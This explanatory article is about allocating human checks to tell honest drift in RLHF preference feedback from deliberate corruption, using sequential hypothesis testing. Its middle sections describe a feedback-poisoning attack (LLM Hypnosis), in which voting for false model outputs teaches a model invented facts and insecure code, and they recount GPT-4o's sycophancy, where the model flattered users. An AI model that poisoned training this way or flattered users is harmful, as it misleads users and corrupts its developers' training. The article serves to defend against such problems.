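# Allocating a limited human verification budget across incoming preference feedback

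## What a change in preference feedback can mean and what a check can show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgements of their output. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, picks the better of two answers to the same question or gives a single answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. Each such comparison or vote is a piece of preference feedback. Developers rely on this feedback because most people can tell which of two answers is better, though nobody can write a formula for a good one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an introductory book on RLHF, Lambert describes such data as a stand-in for human preferences that developers cannot model precisely.

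The pattern of preference feedback sometimes changes after a system goes into use. People's preferences may have changed, or someone may be submitting votes that don't reflect any real person's preference. The developer should follow the change in the first case and discard the new votes in the second, but the two can look the same in the raw counts. Human reviewers could settle many individual cases by investigating them, but they have time for only a small part of the feedback, so the developer has to decide which votes, raters and weeks they should check.

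### How votes train a model

Developers often do not train a chatbot on votes directly. They first fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score and whose purpose is to predict which answers people will prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on chatbots that remember their users, sets out the usual formula. If R(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

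P(a over b) = σ(R(q, a) − R(q, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores correspond to an even split of votes between two answers. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73% of votes for the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Training raises the scores of the answers that raters chose relative to those they rejected, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. The formula doesn't include who voted, so a thousand votes from one person with a thousand accounts move the scores as far as the same votes from a thousand people.

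Developers keep collecting comparisons partly because the chatbot keeps changing. Each model writes differently, and Lambert argues that comparisons are most useful when raters judge answers from the model being trained or a close relative of it. Lambert concedes that this need is not well documented, though reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe several rounds of RLHF. Vendors deliver paid comparisons in weekly batches, typically for about six weeks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a longer cycle at Meta, which took its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, collecting new conversations and judgements along the way. Meta relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators and treated users' reactions as an auxiliary signal, because the reactions stayed noisy even after extensive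 filtering. Some methods rely more on user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) treats a heart emoji on an answer as approval, on the grounds that such reactions are plentiful enough, hard to misread and correlated with whether people keep using the product.

### Drift and corruption

Feedback can also change because of drift, a real change over time in what the people giving it prefer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured a clear case on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can also vote that both are bad. The paper used 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. A change in who visited the site cannot fully explain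 the rise, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month within votes from the same network address, a proxy for the same voter. The drift did not extend to visitors' choices between the two models, since the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend in 2024.

Some of one person's preferences can also drift while others stay the same. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of a user who once wanted concise answers and now wants detailed explanations, but cares about factual accuracy as much as before.

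Corruption is feedback that someone has deliberately altered or invented so that it does not express the preference of its supposed source. One person may run hundreds of accounts, take over other people's accounts, pay annotators to vote a certain way, or edit the stored votes. Careless clicking also produces false votes, but it is not corruption in this sense because nobody directs it. Corruption is a practical concern because there are documented cases of user votes changing a chatbot's behaviour.

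This invented example is simple enough to reuse for each method. A chatbot receives 10,000 comparisons a week from 200 accounts, an average of 50 each, and 30% of the comparisons, or 3,000, are about code. At first, raters split evenly between shorter and longer answers on every subject. Then the share preferring the shorter answer rises to 95% on code and stays at 50% on everything else. The share over the whole stream rises to only 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 50% = 63.5%. To see how large the change on code is, the developer has to divide the stream into strata, which are parts defined by an observable feature such as topic, rater group or week.

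Programmers may have grown tired of long explanations around the few lines they asked for, or someone may be casting false votes to make the chatbot write short code answers. In the second case, if honest raters still split evenly, 90% of the code comparisons have to be false to reach 95% (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95). That is 2,700 false comparisons a week, which takes 180 accounts if all accounts vote equally often on code, and fewer if the false ones vote more often.

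### What each mistake costs

Suppose the developer accepts the new votes as genuine, but they are false. The reward model, which used to score short and long code answers equally on average, learns to score short ones about 2.9 higher. The retrained chatbot then gives short code answers to everyone, including the half of its users who prefer long ones. An attacker could do more harm by using the same accounts to favour code with a particular security hole, which the developer's training would then spread.

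The opposite mistake is to discard votes from people who really have changed their minds. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy derive a lower bound on the resulting loss. If a fraction f of users reverse their preferences at time T₀ and the model never updates, the expected loss by time T is at least f × (T − T₀) × Δ, where Δ is the average gap, for those users, between the answer they now like best and the one the model keeps choosing. The loss therefore keeps growing for as long as the model goes without updating. They also simulated reversals by inverting some users' ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. With 75% of users reversed, a system that never updated scored 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1, while picking answers at random scored 0.537. This test is harsh, since few people come to dislike everything they used to like. With 25% reversed,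 the system without updates still beat random choice, 0.604 to 0.548.

Freezing the model stops votes from corrupting it, but also stops it from adapting when preferences switch. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that acts for one user over T rounds and errs whenever its action differs from what the user currently wants. The paper proves that if the agent never uses the feedback it gets after acting, its expected number of errors grows in proportion to T, even if preferences switch only once.

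The proof uses only two actions, A and B. A is right until a switch at a random round out of T, and B is right from then on. An agent that ignores corrections cannot adjust its choices to when the switch happened. At round t, A is wrong with probability t/T and B with probability (T − t)/T. The agent's best strategy is to choose A for the first half and B for the second, which gives about T/4 errors on average, or 250 in 1,000 rounds. An agent that updates after its first error following a switch makes at most one error per switch, however long it runs.

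Tests with simulated users support this. In household robot tasks, an agent that could ask questions beforehand but didn't learn from corrections succeeded 35.7% of the time after the users' preferences had changed. An agent with no memory did better (44.8%), because the first agent was confident in its stored notes and had stopped asking questions. An agent that used both questions and corrections reached 68.8%. In online shopping the gap was smaller, 56.0% against 70.3%.

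All of this assumes that corrections are truthful, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not explicitly handle mistaken feedback. If an agent rewrites its memory after one correction, an attacker can mislead it with one false correction. The result rules out freezing the agent's memory, but it does not justify following every vote.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies an assistant that remembers a single user's preferences, where a new statement may come from the user or from text that an attacker planted in a document. It considers rules that decide whether to accept the statement using only how long ago the old belief was last confirmed and the channel through which the new statement came. Against an attacker who knows the defence, the rate at which any such rule accepts planted claims plus the rate at which it rejects genuine ones is at least 1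 − δ, where δ is the total variation distance between genuine and planted claims on those two features. This distance is 0 if the attacker imitates honest users perfectly and 1 if the features always distinguish planted claims from genuine ones. With δ = 0.2, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted claims must reject at least 70% of genuine ones.

Their tests show the same trade-off. A memory that favoured recent statements followed 85.7% of genuine changes, but 51.6% of attacks on it succeeded. When the memory trusted only the user's own channel, 20.0% of attacks succeeded, but it followed only 74.1% of genuine changes. These figures are for one user's memory, but the reasoning behind the inequality also applies to pooled votes whenever an attacker can copy the features that a rule uses. Studying more of the history can help, at least against an attacker who does not adapt. Asking someone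 avoids the limit because it adds information that the stream did not contain.

### Four kinds of check

A check is one human verification of a single piece of feedback, rater or item. In the example, the developer has a budget of 200 checks a week, enough to cover every account once or 2% of the comparisons. The table shows the expected result of each of four kinds of check on the new code votes.

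| Check | If the change is drift | If the change is corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the account holder to confirm the vote | Confirms | Denies if someone else cast or altered the vote; confirms if the attacker owns the account |
| Put the comparison to the same person again | Usually the same answer | The same answer, if the attacker owns the account |
| Ask a trusted reviewer for a fresh judgement | Shorter answer about 95% of the time | Shorter answer about 50% of the time |
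| Compare with an old gold answer that favours the longer text | Mismatch | Mismatch |

Asking a person to confirm a vote checks whether it came from them. A denial points to a stolen account or an altered record, unless the person has forgotten the vote. A confirmation proves little, because attackers who opened the accounts themselves will confirm every vote. Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem with their filter that trusted only the user's channel, since text can come from the user without expressing the user's preference. Attacks planted in outside documents succeeded 4.8% of the time, but 43.6% succeeded when the user had unwittingly pasted the attacker's text into the conversation.

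Asking the same person again tests whether a judgement is stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but almost a third of these honest repeats came out differently, so one reversal is poor evidence of fraud. An attacker using a script may well be more consistent than any honest rater. The check is more useful for hijacked accounts, because their real owners will answer from their own taste. Hossain and colleagues prove that a question is worth asking when its cost plus the chance of a wrong reply is below the error rate without it. Their proof assumes that the real user replies, which is uncertain with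 anonymous accounts.

A gold item is a comparison with an answer fixed in advance, which the developer mixes in with ordinary work to test a rater. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, list "Once Done, Forever Valid" among seven myths about human annotation. In their example, annotators would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001, and each label was valid for its time. Gold answers about style can also become outdated. If the developer stored a code question a year ago with the longer answer marked as correct, a programmer who has honestly come to prefer short answers now fails that item, and so does an attacker voting for short answers. Both explanations predict the failure, so the failure alone doesn't favour either.

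Gold items about facts stay valid longer than those about preferences. A program that does not run remains a worse answer than one that does, even if tastes change. Such items also catch people who click at random, but an attacker who only wants to promote brevity can answer all of them correctly. Aroyo and Welty's remedy for outdated gold answers is to keep collecting labels, which in practice means paying for new judgements.

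A fresh judgement comes from a trusted reviewer, someone whose judgement the developer assumes is uncorrupted, though it may be noisy. The reviewer sees the question and both answers, but not the vote, and chooses an answer. Reviewers should pick the shorter answer in about 95% of the code comparisons if programmers' taste has really changed, and in about 50% if the votes are false and honest taste hasn't changed. On other subjects, the expected rate is 50% under both explanations, so a check there can't distinguish them.

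These predictions hold only if the reviewers share the tastes of the people who use the chatbot. Staff trained under last year's guidelines might still split evenly after users' tastes had changed, and the developer would then mistake honest users for attackers. Recruiting reviewers from users whose identity the developer has confirmed lowers that risk. Reviewers as inconsistent as the ten participants who repeated their comparisons would also pull the 95% down towards 50%, and the developer would need more checks to detect the difference.

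## Two cases in which user votes changed a chatbot

In two cases from 2025, user votes changed a chatbot in ways its developer would not want. In an experiment at MIT, the votes came from a simulated attacker, and in an update to ChatGPT, they came from ordinary users who voted sincerely.

### An attacker with only prompts and votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied how one ordinary user could change a chatbot that its developer retrains on user feedback. This user can enter prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down, but cannot write the chatbot's answers or edit the training data directly. Many developers have considered such votes low-risk because thousands of other people also vote and because votes seemed likely to affect tone more than facts.

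The attacker words requests so that the model sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes a sound one, and the attacker then votes for the false ones. Because the model wrote the false text, the stored record looks the same as one from a user who liked an answer. These votes are corruption because the attacker doesn't think the false answer is better and only wants other people to receive it.

Hillel and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and cross-checked the results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. A typical training set had 2,000 pieces of feedback, with 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from a public dataset that stood in for honest users.

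They trained the models with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that adjusts a chatbot directly from single votes, without a separate reward model. Let r be the logarithm of the ratio between the chatbot's current probability of giving an answer and its probability before training. A vote f, equal to 1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down, adds a loss of

1 − σ(f × β × (r − z₀)),

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's formula, β is a constant (0.1 here) and z₀ is the average of r over the chatbot's current answers to that request. Training lowers the total loss, so approved answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

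Hillel and colleagues tried to make the model treat an invented animal called the wag as real, repeat false financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and write code that skips a security check on the server it contacts. After training, they asked the model plain questions without the attacker's special wording.

In multiple-choice questions about invented animals, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it, or 65% when the attacker's requests had also contained the question. For financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. When the model had to choose between secure and insecure code, it chose the insecure version 53% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at such scores would not have noticed the attack.

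Results were mixed for free answers, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. The model left out the security check in 60% of the programs it wrote. But when asked openly about the wag or the financial news, it answered much as it had before the attack, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 votes were false. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false votes among 10,000, 16% of free answers contained false claims. When Hillel and colleagues instead put false examples straight into the training data, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open questions. An attacker who has to obtain the text from the model is therefore much more limited, at least on facts. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily strengthen something a model already does, such as writing careless code, than teach it a new claim that contradicts what it has already learned.

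The number of false votes mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 false votes among 10,000 honest pieces of feedback, the model chose the false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no false votes. Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that the false votes all push the model towards the same answer, while honest votes on other subjects hardly affect that answer.

In the example stream, 100 votes are 1% of a week's comparisons, or what two average accounts cast. The attacker who wanted short code answers needed 2,700 false comparisons a week because honest programmers were voting on the same question, whereas nobody else votes on an invented headline. The 100 false votes would barely change the weekly totals, and a random sample of 200 comparisons would contain about two of them.

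The experiments' set-up makes the danger to a commercial chatbot hard to judge. Hillel and colleagues simulated the attacker's records instead of attacking a live product, although they confirmed that three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, produced the false text in 43% to 68% of attempts. Commercial developers may filter feedback in ways that outsiders cannot test. Each experiment trained a model on one batch of feedback, so it is unclear whether later honest votes would undo the change.

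The training method also makes a large difference. Hillel and colleagues repeated the attack on invented animals with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. The false choice appeared in 11% of multiple-choice questions, measured relative to the model before training, and in 5% of free answers. They call these rates comparable to the KTO result, but both are far below 51% or 65%.

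As in the code example, the attacker would confirm the vote and give the same answer again, and gold items would help only if one of them covered the chosen falsehood. A trusted reviewer could catch the vote by judging the content, but one who checks only whether the answer followed the user's request might approve it, since the request invited that answer. The reviewer also has to look up the share index or recognise the missing security check, and many annotators hired to compare writing style could not spot the missing check.

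### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The model also encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans.

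OpenAI published two statements within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI's training scores each answer with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

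Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The votes probably made the flattery worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler internal diagnosis, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

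Some invented numbers show how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' votes score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the votes count w times as much as the main signal, training favours the flattering answer when w is above 0.4 (0.5w > 0.2). Below that weight, the votes can still help in other cases, such as flagging answers that failed to load or ignored the question.

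Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The users who got the update liked it, and four employees told the New York Times that these users were also more likely to come back each day. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up votes, the same kind of feedback that the model had just been trained to get.

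Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said in its second statement that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

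After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give expert testers more weight and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. The withdrawal was only a partial remedy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered sycophantic.

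In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measuring long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same week, reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

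### Honest feedback that is a poor guide

No attacker was involved in the GPT-4o episode, so asking users to confirm their votes a minute later would probably have revealed nothing, because most would have voted the same way. A week later, some might have changed their minds, especially if they had acted on bad advice. The delay therefore matters if the check is meant to test more than consistency.

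The trusted reviewer's answer depends on who is reviewing. Reviewers who share users' tastes might well have liked the flattering answers, as the people in the A/B test did. The testers who noticed a problem were experienced staff who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Gold items could also have exposed the problem if OpenAI had written some in which the frank answer was correct. But developers usually take a failed gold item as a sign that the rater is careless or dishonest, which these users were not.

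An audit therefore needs a third possible finding besides drift and corruption, that the feedback is honest but a poor guide for training. To identify it, the developer has to check separately whether honest users share the preference and whether the preferred answers meet a standard that does not depend on votes.

| Finding | Do honest users share the preference? | Do the preferred answers meet the standard? | Response |
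|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Yes | Yes | Follow the votes |
| Corruption | No | Sometimes: a short answer may, insecure code does not | Discard the false votes |
| Honest but misleading feedback | Yes | No | Keep the votes as a record of what users like, but limit their weight in training |

Feedback can be misleading even when its pattern hasn't changed. OpenAI did not say in either of its statements that users had started to like flattery more in April 2025. It had changed the weight it gave to their votes, so a developer who audits feedback only when the pattern of votes shifts could have missed the problem.

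A developer could misuse the third finding by calling any unwelcome drift misleading. Some users' preference for GPT-4o was sincere and lasting. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, it said it had earlier restored access after some paying users said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It also used their feedback to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A developer can reasonably follow a preference for warmth without letting the chatbot praise a bad business plan. A developer should have evidence of harm or error before overruling honest users, such as a false statement in the answer or a later complaint from the same person.

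Such evidence is hard to get from votes, since users can't vote against a fault they haven't noticed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which AI models look for conversations where the user's mood gets worse and then work out what the chatbot did wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, and users seemed not to have noticed some of the faults. The method could help a developer decide where to use human checks, but it may be poorly suited to detecting flattery, which tends to improve the user's mood at first.

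In the code example, suppose that reviewers recruited from confirmed users choose the shorter answer in 95 of 100 comparisons, as drift predicts. Engineers then run both programs from each comparison and find that 30 of the shorter ones fail, compared with 10 of the longer ones. The users do want shorter answers, but training on their votes alone could also teach the chatbot to write code that breaks. The developer could follow the votes on length and add a separate reward for code that runs, much as OpenAI added a sycophancy score. If each engineer's test of a pair counts as one check, the 100 votes and 100 tests use the whole week's budget of 200 checks.

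## Choosing the checks on which two explanations disagree most

A developer who only wants to tell drift from corruption needs far fewer than 100 fresh judgements. In *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959, reprinted 1992), the statistician Herman Chernoff gave a rule for choosing experiments one at a time. After each result, the experimenter identifies the best-supported hypothesis and picks the experiment that best separates it from the others. Engineers have since developed the idea, under the names controlled sensing and active hypothesis testing, for problems such as finding the compromised part of a computer network. In preference feedback, each check is an experiment, and the first two hypotheses to separate are drift and corruption.

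### What one check is worth

In the example stream, a trusted reviewer is expected to choose the shorter of two code answers 95% of the time under drift and 50% of the time under corruption. Choosing the shorter answer is therefore 1.9 times as likely under drift as under corruption (0.95/0.50), and choosing the longer one is 10 times as likely under corruption as under drift (0.50/0.05). These numbers are likelihood ratios. The ratios from independent checks multiply, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms. The running total is the log-likelihood ratio, measured in nats. Each choice of the shorter answer adds 0.642 to the total in favour of drift, and each choice of the longer answer subtracts 2.303.

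In Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, the developer sets an upper and a lower limit and keeps checking until the total reaches one of them. For odds of 100 to 1 in either direction, the limits are +4.605 and −4.605, since 4.605 is the natural logarithm of 100. Eight shorter answers in a row would reach the limit for drift, at odds of 170 to 1, and two longer answers at the start would reach the limit for corruption.

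These limits keep the probability of each wrong verdict to at most 1%. Every sequence of results that ends in a verdict of drift is at least 100 times as probable under drift as under corruption. The probabilities of all those sequences add up to at most 1 if drift is true, so they add up to at most 0.01 if corruption is true. The same argument limits the probability of a verdict of corruption when drift is true, and it holds however the developer picked each check. The odds cover only the evidence from the checks, so a developer who already thought drift three times as likely as corruption would finish at 300 to 1 after checks that favored drift by 100 to 1.

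The length of the test depends on the average evidence from one check, which is the KL divergence. For a check with two possible results, where the first has probability p under the true hypothesis and q under the rival,

KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If drift is true, this comes to 0.95 × 0.642 − 0.05 × 2.303 = 0.495 nats, and the total takes about 9 checks to reach 4.605. If corruption is true, it comes to 0.830 nats, or about 6 checks. Corruption is quicker to confirm because, if it is true, reviewers choose the longer answer half the time, and each of those choices is strong evidence against drift. Chernoff (1973) explains in a later survey, *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, that KL divergence matters because it measures how fast the probability of the false hypothesis approaches zero.

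### Chernoff's rule on the example stream

Wald's test tells the developer when to stop but offers only one kind of check. Chernoff's rule adds the choice of check:

1. Find the hypothesis that makes the results so far most probable.
2. For each available check, calculate the KL divergence of this leading hypothesis from its rival, and choose the check with the largest value.
3. Make the check and add its evidence to the total.
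4. Stop if the leader is ahead by the chosen limit. Otherwise go back to the first step.

A check outside code has a KL divergence of 0, so the developer checks only code, whichever hypothesis leads.

| Comparisons checked | True hypothesis | Nats per check | Checks for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, topics ignored | Drift | 0.037 | About 125 |
| Random, analysed by topic | Drift | 0.148 | About 31 |
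| Code only | Drift | 0.495 | About 9 |
| Code only | Corruption | 0.830 | About 6 |
| Code only, reviewer reports the opposite answer 10% of the time | Drift | 0.288 | About 16 |

A developer who ignores topics can only compare the two rates for the whole stream, 63.5% and 50%. Noting the topic of each comparison takes almost no effort and cuts the number of checks needed by three quarters. Restricting the checks to code cuts it again, because 70% of random checks fall on subjects where they can't help tell the two explanations apart.

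These figures ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last result carries the total past the limit. Including it, by summing over every possible sequence of results, gives the code-only test an average of 10.0 checks under drift and 6.4 under corruption. There is little room to improve on these averages. *Sequential Controlled Sensing for Composite Multihypothesis Testing* (Deshmukh, Bhashyam and Veeravalli, 2019) gives a lower bound on the average number of checks that applies at any error rate. At 1%, the bound is 0.98 × ln 99 divided by the best KL divergence, or 9.1 checks under drift. A developer who fixed the number of code checks in advance would need 17 to keep both error rates below 1%.

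Reviewer noise matters more than overshoot. Joseph, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing*, model it by assuming that each observation is reversed with a known probability. At 10%, the expected rate of shorter answers under drift falls from 95% to 86%, and the number of checks needed rises from 9 to 16. The ten people who repeated their comparisons agreed with themselves only 68% of the time. If random slips explain this, each answer was wrong about 20% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and reviewers like them would need about 30 checks.

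### What the optimality result covers

Chernoff proved that the rule is asymptotically optimal: no method does substantially better when the developer requires a very small probability of error. If α is that probability, the average number of checks approaches ln(1/α) divided by the best available KL divergence. A method can improve on this average under one hypothesis only by doing worse by an order of magnitude under another.

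The proof requires the developer to know the probability of every result under every hypothesis. The results must also be independent of one another once the developer has chosen the checks. Chernoff assumed a finite number of hypotheses, but *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) removed that restriction. The original proof also needed every check to distinguish every pair of hypotheses at least slightly. The example stream breaks this condition because checks outside code do not distinguish the hypotheses at all.

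Chernoff's condition matters little with two hypotheses. With more, the first few results may favor a false one, and the developer then chooses checks as if it were true. Those checks may give little evidence about which of the other hypotheses is true. Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, therefore have the experimenter occasionally pick a check uniformly at random, whichever hypothesis leads, so that every useful kind of check keeps recurring. They prove that this version reaches the same limit without Chernoff's condition.

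Chernoff's rule can be further from the theoretical limit at ordinary error rates than at very low ones. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, simulated adaptive exams with 268 questions from a US national science assessment, using the rule to pick each question and place a student in an achievement level. For students close to a boundary between levels, the rule needed 1.29 to 1.68 times the theoretical minimum at an error rate of 0.01%, and 2.59 to 3.98 times the minimum at 10%.

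Most of the excess came from stopping too late. The stopping limit was so cautious that the most important error occurred at most a fifth as often as allowed. In the exam with two levels, the rule used only 8% to 15% more questions than the minimum for the error rates it achieved. A developer with a cautious stopping limit should therefore plan for two or three times the number of checks that the simple formula gives. The example stream avoids most of this excess because each hypothesis predicts a single known rate.

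### Searching for one false group

Sometimes the developer knows that one source is false but not which one. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (Cohen and Zhao, 2014) studies M processes, exactly one of which is abnormal. Each process's suspicion score is its log-likelihood ratio, which is updated whenever that process is checked. An experimenter who can check one process at a time can finish either by building up evidence against the most suspicious process or by clearing all the others. Let A be the KL divergence of abnormal results from normal ones, and N the divergence in the other direction. The first way gathers evidence at rate A, and the second at rate N/(M − 1) because it spreads the checks over M − 1 processes. The experimenter always checks the process with the highest score if A is at least N/(M − 1), and the one with the second highest otherwise.

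Suppose the 200 accounts form 20 groups and one group's votes are false. On comparisons with a fairly clear answer, reviewers agree with an honest group's vote 90% of the time and with the false group's vote 50% of the time. Then A is 0.511, which is greater than N/(M − 1) = 0.368/19 = 0.019, so the developer checks the most suspicious group. Each time a reviewer agrees with that group's vote, the group's score falls. If another group's score is then higher, the developer checks that group next.

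In *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) simulated a search for one coin that landed heads 45% of the time among others that landed heads 50% of the time, stopping at odds of 99 to 1. With 3 coins, Chernoff's rule took 1,518 tosses on average, compared with 2,695 when coins were chosen at random. With 12 coins, it took 6,060 compared with 24,206. The rule's advantage grew with the number of coins, but so did the error in the simple formula, which predicts about 920 tosses for any number of coins. Most of the tosses beyond that prediction went to trying each coin until the odd one was clearly ahead.

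They also found a case where Chernoff's rule performed poorly. In another test with 3 coins, the rule required a random choice between the two coins that were not leading, and it took 201 tosses on average. Always picking the coin of the strongest rival took 115. Cohen and Zhao's second-highest rule makes the same choice, and they proved that it reaches the same limit as Chernoff's randomised version. Meeter and colleagues attributed some of the waste to "initial bungling", and Chernoff later accepted the criticism that his rule relies on an estimate from a few observations as much as on one from many.

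### When the stated rates are wrong

The example test requires the developer to state both rates, 95% and 50%, in advance. Suppose reviewers really choose the shorter answer 75% of the time. The average check then moves the total by 0.75 × 0.642 − 0.25 × 2.303 = −0.094, towards corruption, even though reviewers do prefer short answers. The average check moves the total towards corruption whenever the true rate is below about 78%. The test can still finish at odds of 100 to 1, and the developer cannot tell from those odds that both hypotheses are wrong.

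Stricter limits don't solve this problem, because they guard only against bad luck. If drift is the true explanation, raising the limit from odds of 100:1 to 1,000:1 takes fewer than five extra checks. A developer with 200 checks a week can easily make bad luck negligible, so a badly chosen hypothesis is the greater danger.

One remedy is to test ranges instead of single rates. Drift could mean any rate above 80%, and corruption any rate below 60%. The lower bound of Deshmukh and colleagues then implies that a true rate of 95% requires at least 13.5 checks on average instead of 9.1, because the developer also has to rule out a rate just below 60%. A true rate only slightly above 80% requires at least about 49. The method of Deshmukh and colleagues approaches the bound for very small error rates, but at an error rate of 1% its stopping limit is at least 8.9 nats, compared with 4.6 for the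 simple test. The ranges need a gap between them because if they met at 70%, the KL divergence would shrink to zero near the boundary, and Chernoff's optimality result would fail there. Other tests stay valid when the developer inspects results continuously and doesn't specify distributions, though they usually need more checks.

### When checks depend on one another

Suppose half of programmers honestly prefer short code answers every time and the other half honestly prefer long ones every time. If a single reviewer makes all the checks, the result depends on that person's taste. When the votes are false, the developer will still declare drift 50% of the time, instead of at most 1%. Choosing a different reviewer at random for each check solves this problem, but it doesn't help if the comparisons are related, for example because they all come from one long conversation.

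Dependence between accounts can also reduce the number of checks needed if the developer knows its pattern. Joseph and colleagues trained neural networks to choose which of several processes to inspect. The networks reached a decision sooner when the processes' conditions were more strongly related, but the traditional Chernoff test did not. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Correlated Combinatorial Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents a Chernoff-style method for observations with correlated noise. With votes, the developer would first have to find out which accounts tend to be honest or false together.

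### Drift and corruption together

An attacker may add false votes to a change that has already begun, so the developer also needs a mixed hypothesis. Suppose code questions divide into short scripts and larger programs. Programmers may really want shorter answers for scripts while the votes on larger programs are false. Reviewers would then choose the shorter answer at these rates:

| Hypothesis | Scripts | Larger programs |
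|---|---|---|
| Drift | 95% | 95% |
| Corruption | 50% | 50% |
| Mixed | 95% | 50% |

If drift and corruption are the only hypotheses, scripts and programs are equally good places to check. With three hypotheses, the test has to distinguish the leading one from both of the others, and the slower of those two comparisons determines when the test ends. In the formulation that Nitinawarat and colleagues use, the developer therefore chooses the mix of checks that maximizes the leading hypothesis's smallest KL divergence from any rival.

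If drift leads, the developer should check only larger programs, since scripts can't separate drift from the mixed hypothesis. If corruption leads, only scripts are useful against both rivals. If the mixed hypothesis leads, the developer needs programs to rule out drift (0.830 nats each) and scripts to rule out corruption (0.495 nats each). The best mix, 37% programs and 63% scripts, gives 0.310 nats per check against each rival, so the test takes about 15 checks.

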